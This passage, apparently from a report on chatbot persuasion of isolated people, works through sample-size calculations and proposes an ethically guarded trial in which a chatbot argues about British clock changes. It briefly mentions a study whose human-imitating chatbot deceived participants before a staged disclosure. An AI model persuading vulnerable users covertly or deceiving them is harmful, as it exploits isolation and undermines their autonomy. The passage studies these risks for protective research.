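In all of these trials, researchers can randomly assign who hears an argument, but not who is isolated. If isolated people change their views more than others, the reason may be something that goes along with isolation, such as depression, poor health, low income, unemployment, age, a recent bereavement, distrust or existing political views. They may also change their views more because they spend more time with chatbots.

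Statistical adjustment helps if the model accounts for the possibility that depressed people both hold different opinions and respond differently to the argument. Even then, it can't correct for causes the researchers didn't measure.

If a company learned that its chatbot shifted isolated users' political views twice as far as other users', it would have reason to act whether the cause was isolation or depression. But anyone hoping to reduce the risk by making people less isolated needs to know the cause.

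Researchers could test that hope without making anyone more isolated. If a befriending scheme has more applicants than volunteers, a lottery could decide who gets a visitor now and who waits six months. Researchers could then test whether people with visitors were less easily persuaded by a chatbot, or heard more disagreement, than those still waiting.

### How many people a trial needs

Most persuasion trials are large enough to show that an argument works, but far too small to show that it works better on lonely people. Suppose a trial has two equal groups, one of which hears the argument. For an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, the total number of people is:

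*N* = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

One open conversation in the eight-week experiment moved people by 0.36 SD. Detecting an effect that large takes only about 242 people.

Now suppose that half the participants are lonely and that the argument moves them by 0.45 SD and the others by 0.27 SD. The average is still 0.36, but the trial now has to detect the difference of 0.18. Because that is half as large, it takes four times as many people. It takes four times as many again because the researchers are comparing two effects, each of which they have measured in only half the sample. If a share *p* of the participants is lonely, the formula becomes:

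*N* = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (*d*² × *p* × (1 − *p*))

| What the trial has to detect | Size (SD) | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| The average effect of an open argument | 0.36 | 242 |
| A difference between lonely and other people, half of them lonely | 0.18 | 3,870 |
| The same difference, one in ten lonely | 0.18 | 10,750 |
| A difference half the size of the covert effect, half of them lonely | 0.017 | 434,000 |

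The last row shows that this method is more or less unusable for studying covert persuasion. The average effect of covert persuasion was so small that even a large relative difference between lonely people and others would be tiny in absolute terms. A trial of 3,000 people could not detect that difference, so a null result would not be reassuring.

Researchers can reduce these numbers by measuring people's views several times beforehand. If earlier answers and other covariates (characteristics measured before the argument) predict a share *R*² of the variation in later answers, the trial needs only 1 − *R*² times as many people. In the eight-week experiment, the standard error (the uncertainty in the estimate) for the open conversation was 0.027 SD with covariates and would have been about 0.055 without them. Covariates that roughly halved the standard error would cut the number of people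 needed to a quarter, from 3,870 to about 970. The covert comparison would still need more than 100,000.

Researchers can also reduce the sample they need by using the full loneliness score instead of splitting people into two groups. If scores follow a bell curve and the effect rises steadily with loneliness, the required sample falls from 3,870 to about 2,470, even without covariates.

### A model protocol

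The trial below would test whether an open argument from a familiar chatbot changes isolated people's views more than other people's. The researchers would supply a new chatbot instead of using people's own companions. A month with a new chatbot is a poor substitute for Derek's two years with Josie, but this design can't damage people's existing relationships with their companions.

| Time | What happens |
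|---|---|
| Weeks 1 to 4 | Everyone talks to the new chatbot for about ten minutes a day |
| End of week 4 | Half have one conversation in which it argues with them, and half discuss something else |
| Weeks 5 and 6 | The chatbot stays available, then closes on a date announced at the start |
| Week 8 | Follow-up survey, then a full explanation |
| Week 12 | Last check on how people are |

During screening, the researchers would measure isolation, loneliness and living alone separately, before anyone knew which group they were in. They would recruit equal numbers of isolated and other adults, about 1,250 in all, to allow for a fifth dropping out. If one adult in ten is isolated by their measure, they would have to screen at least 6,250 people to find 625 isolated adults. They would turn away people who were suicidal, psychotic or planning violence, and put them in touch with help. They would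 not exclude anyone for isolation alone.

The consent form would say that the chatbot may try to change people's minds about a public issue, that it isn't a treatment for loneliness, and when it will close. It wouldn't name the issue. People would have a few days to decide and a phone number for independent advice. The researchers would pay them weekly, so that nobody stayed only to collect a large sum at the end. A warning about persuasion roughly halved its effect in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, and if the difference between isolated and other people halved too, the trial would need four times as many participants. But the participants in the eight-week experiment had also agreed to possible persuasion, and one open conversation still changed their views a lot.

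A suitable topic would be whether Britain should stop changing its clocks twice a year. It is a real political question, but few people have built their identity around it, and the debate doesn't involve blaming a minority. The chatbot would argue against each person's view for about ten minutes, using only claims that the researchers had checked. One conversation is a small dose, but a trial of this size could measure its effect. Every week before the conversation, the researchers would ask participants about clock changes and other policies to get the covariates they need.

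During the trial, software would flag conversations about self-harm or violence, and a trained person would read them the same day. Participants would know this from the consent form. They would report in a short weekly survey whether they were distressed, how often they had seen or spoken to other people, and whether they wanted to continue. Anyone could leave at any time and keep the money they had already earned.

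An independent committee, with at least one member who has been isolated, would have the power to stop the trial. The researchers should write down the rules for pausing or stopping it before they begin. For example, the committee might pause recruitment if more than 2% of isolated participants reported serious distress that they blamed on the chatbot, or if their weekly contact with other people fell by a fifth. A single act of violence or self-harm with a plausible link to the chatbot would stop the trial until the committee had investigated. These thresholds are illustrations, and the isolated people who assess the plan may want stricter ones.

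The explanation at the end would tell all participants, including those who had dropped out, which side the chatbot had argued, show them its instructions and give the best case for the other side. Making them wait four weeks for this seems acceptable when the chatbot has made true claims about clocks, though it would be hard to defend if the chatbot had lied about asylum seekers. The wait would allow the researchers to find out whether isolated people hold on to a new opinion for longer because nobody argues with them. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), a study of a chatbot that imitated human behaviour, revealed its deceptions in stages during an interview and then offered participants the chance to withdraw their data. This trial should also let participants withdraw their data after the explanation.

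The follow-up should check how participants are doing as well as what they think. Guingrich and Graziano contacted their participants four weeks after the trial to see whether those assigned to Replika were still using it. In the study proposed here, the final survey would repeat the questions about loneliness and contact and ask whether people had replaced the chatbot with another one. If isolated participants were worse off than when they started, the researchers would owe them practical help as well as an apology.

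Closing the chatbot may be the riskiest part of a study. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on research led by Julian De Freitas, who analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after major changes to Replika and ChatGPT. When Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play in February 2023, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38%. When OpenAI changed ChatGPT in August 2025, after announcing the change in advance, the share rose from 20% to 33%. The warning may have helped, but Replika's users probably had more intimate relationships to lose. Among posts that expressed this kind of loss, 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health. People who post on these forums are probably unusually keen users, so the figures may overstate how strongly most people react.

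Researchers would tell participants before they started when the chatbot would close, and remind them during the last two weeks. In that time the chatbot would be available on fewer days, and it would never ask anyone to stay. On the last day it would say a plain goodbye, and participants could keep a copy of their conversations. That week, a researcher would call everyone who wanted a call and give details of local groups to those who were interested.
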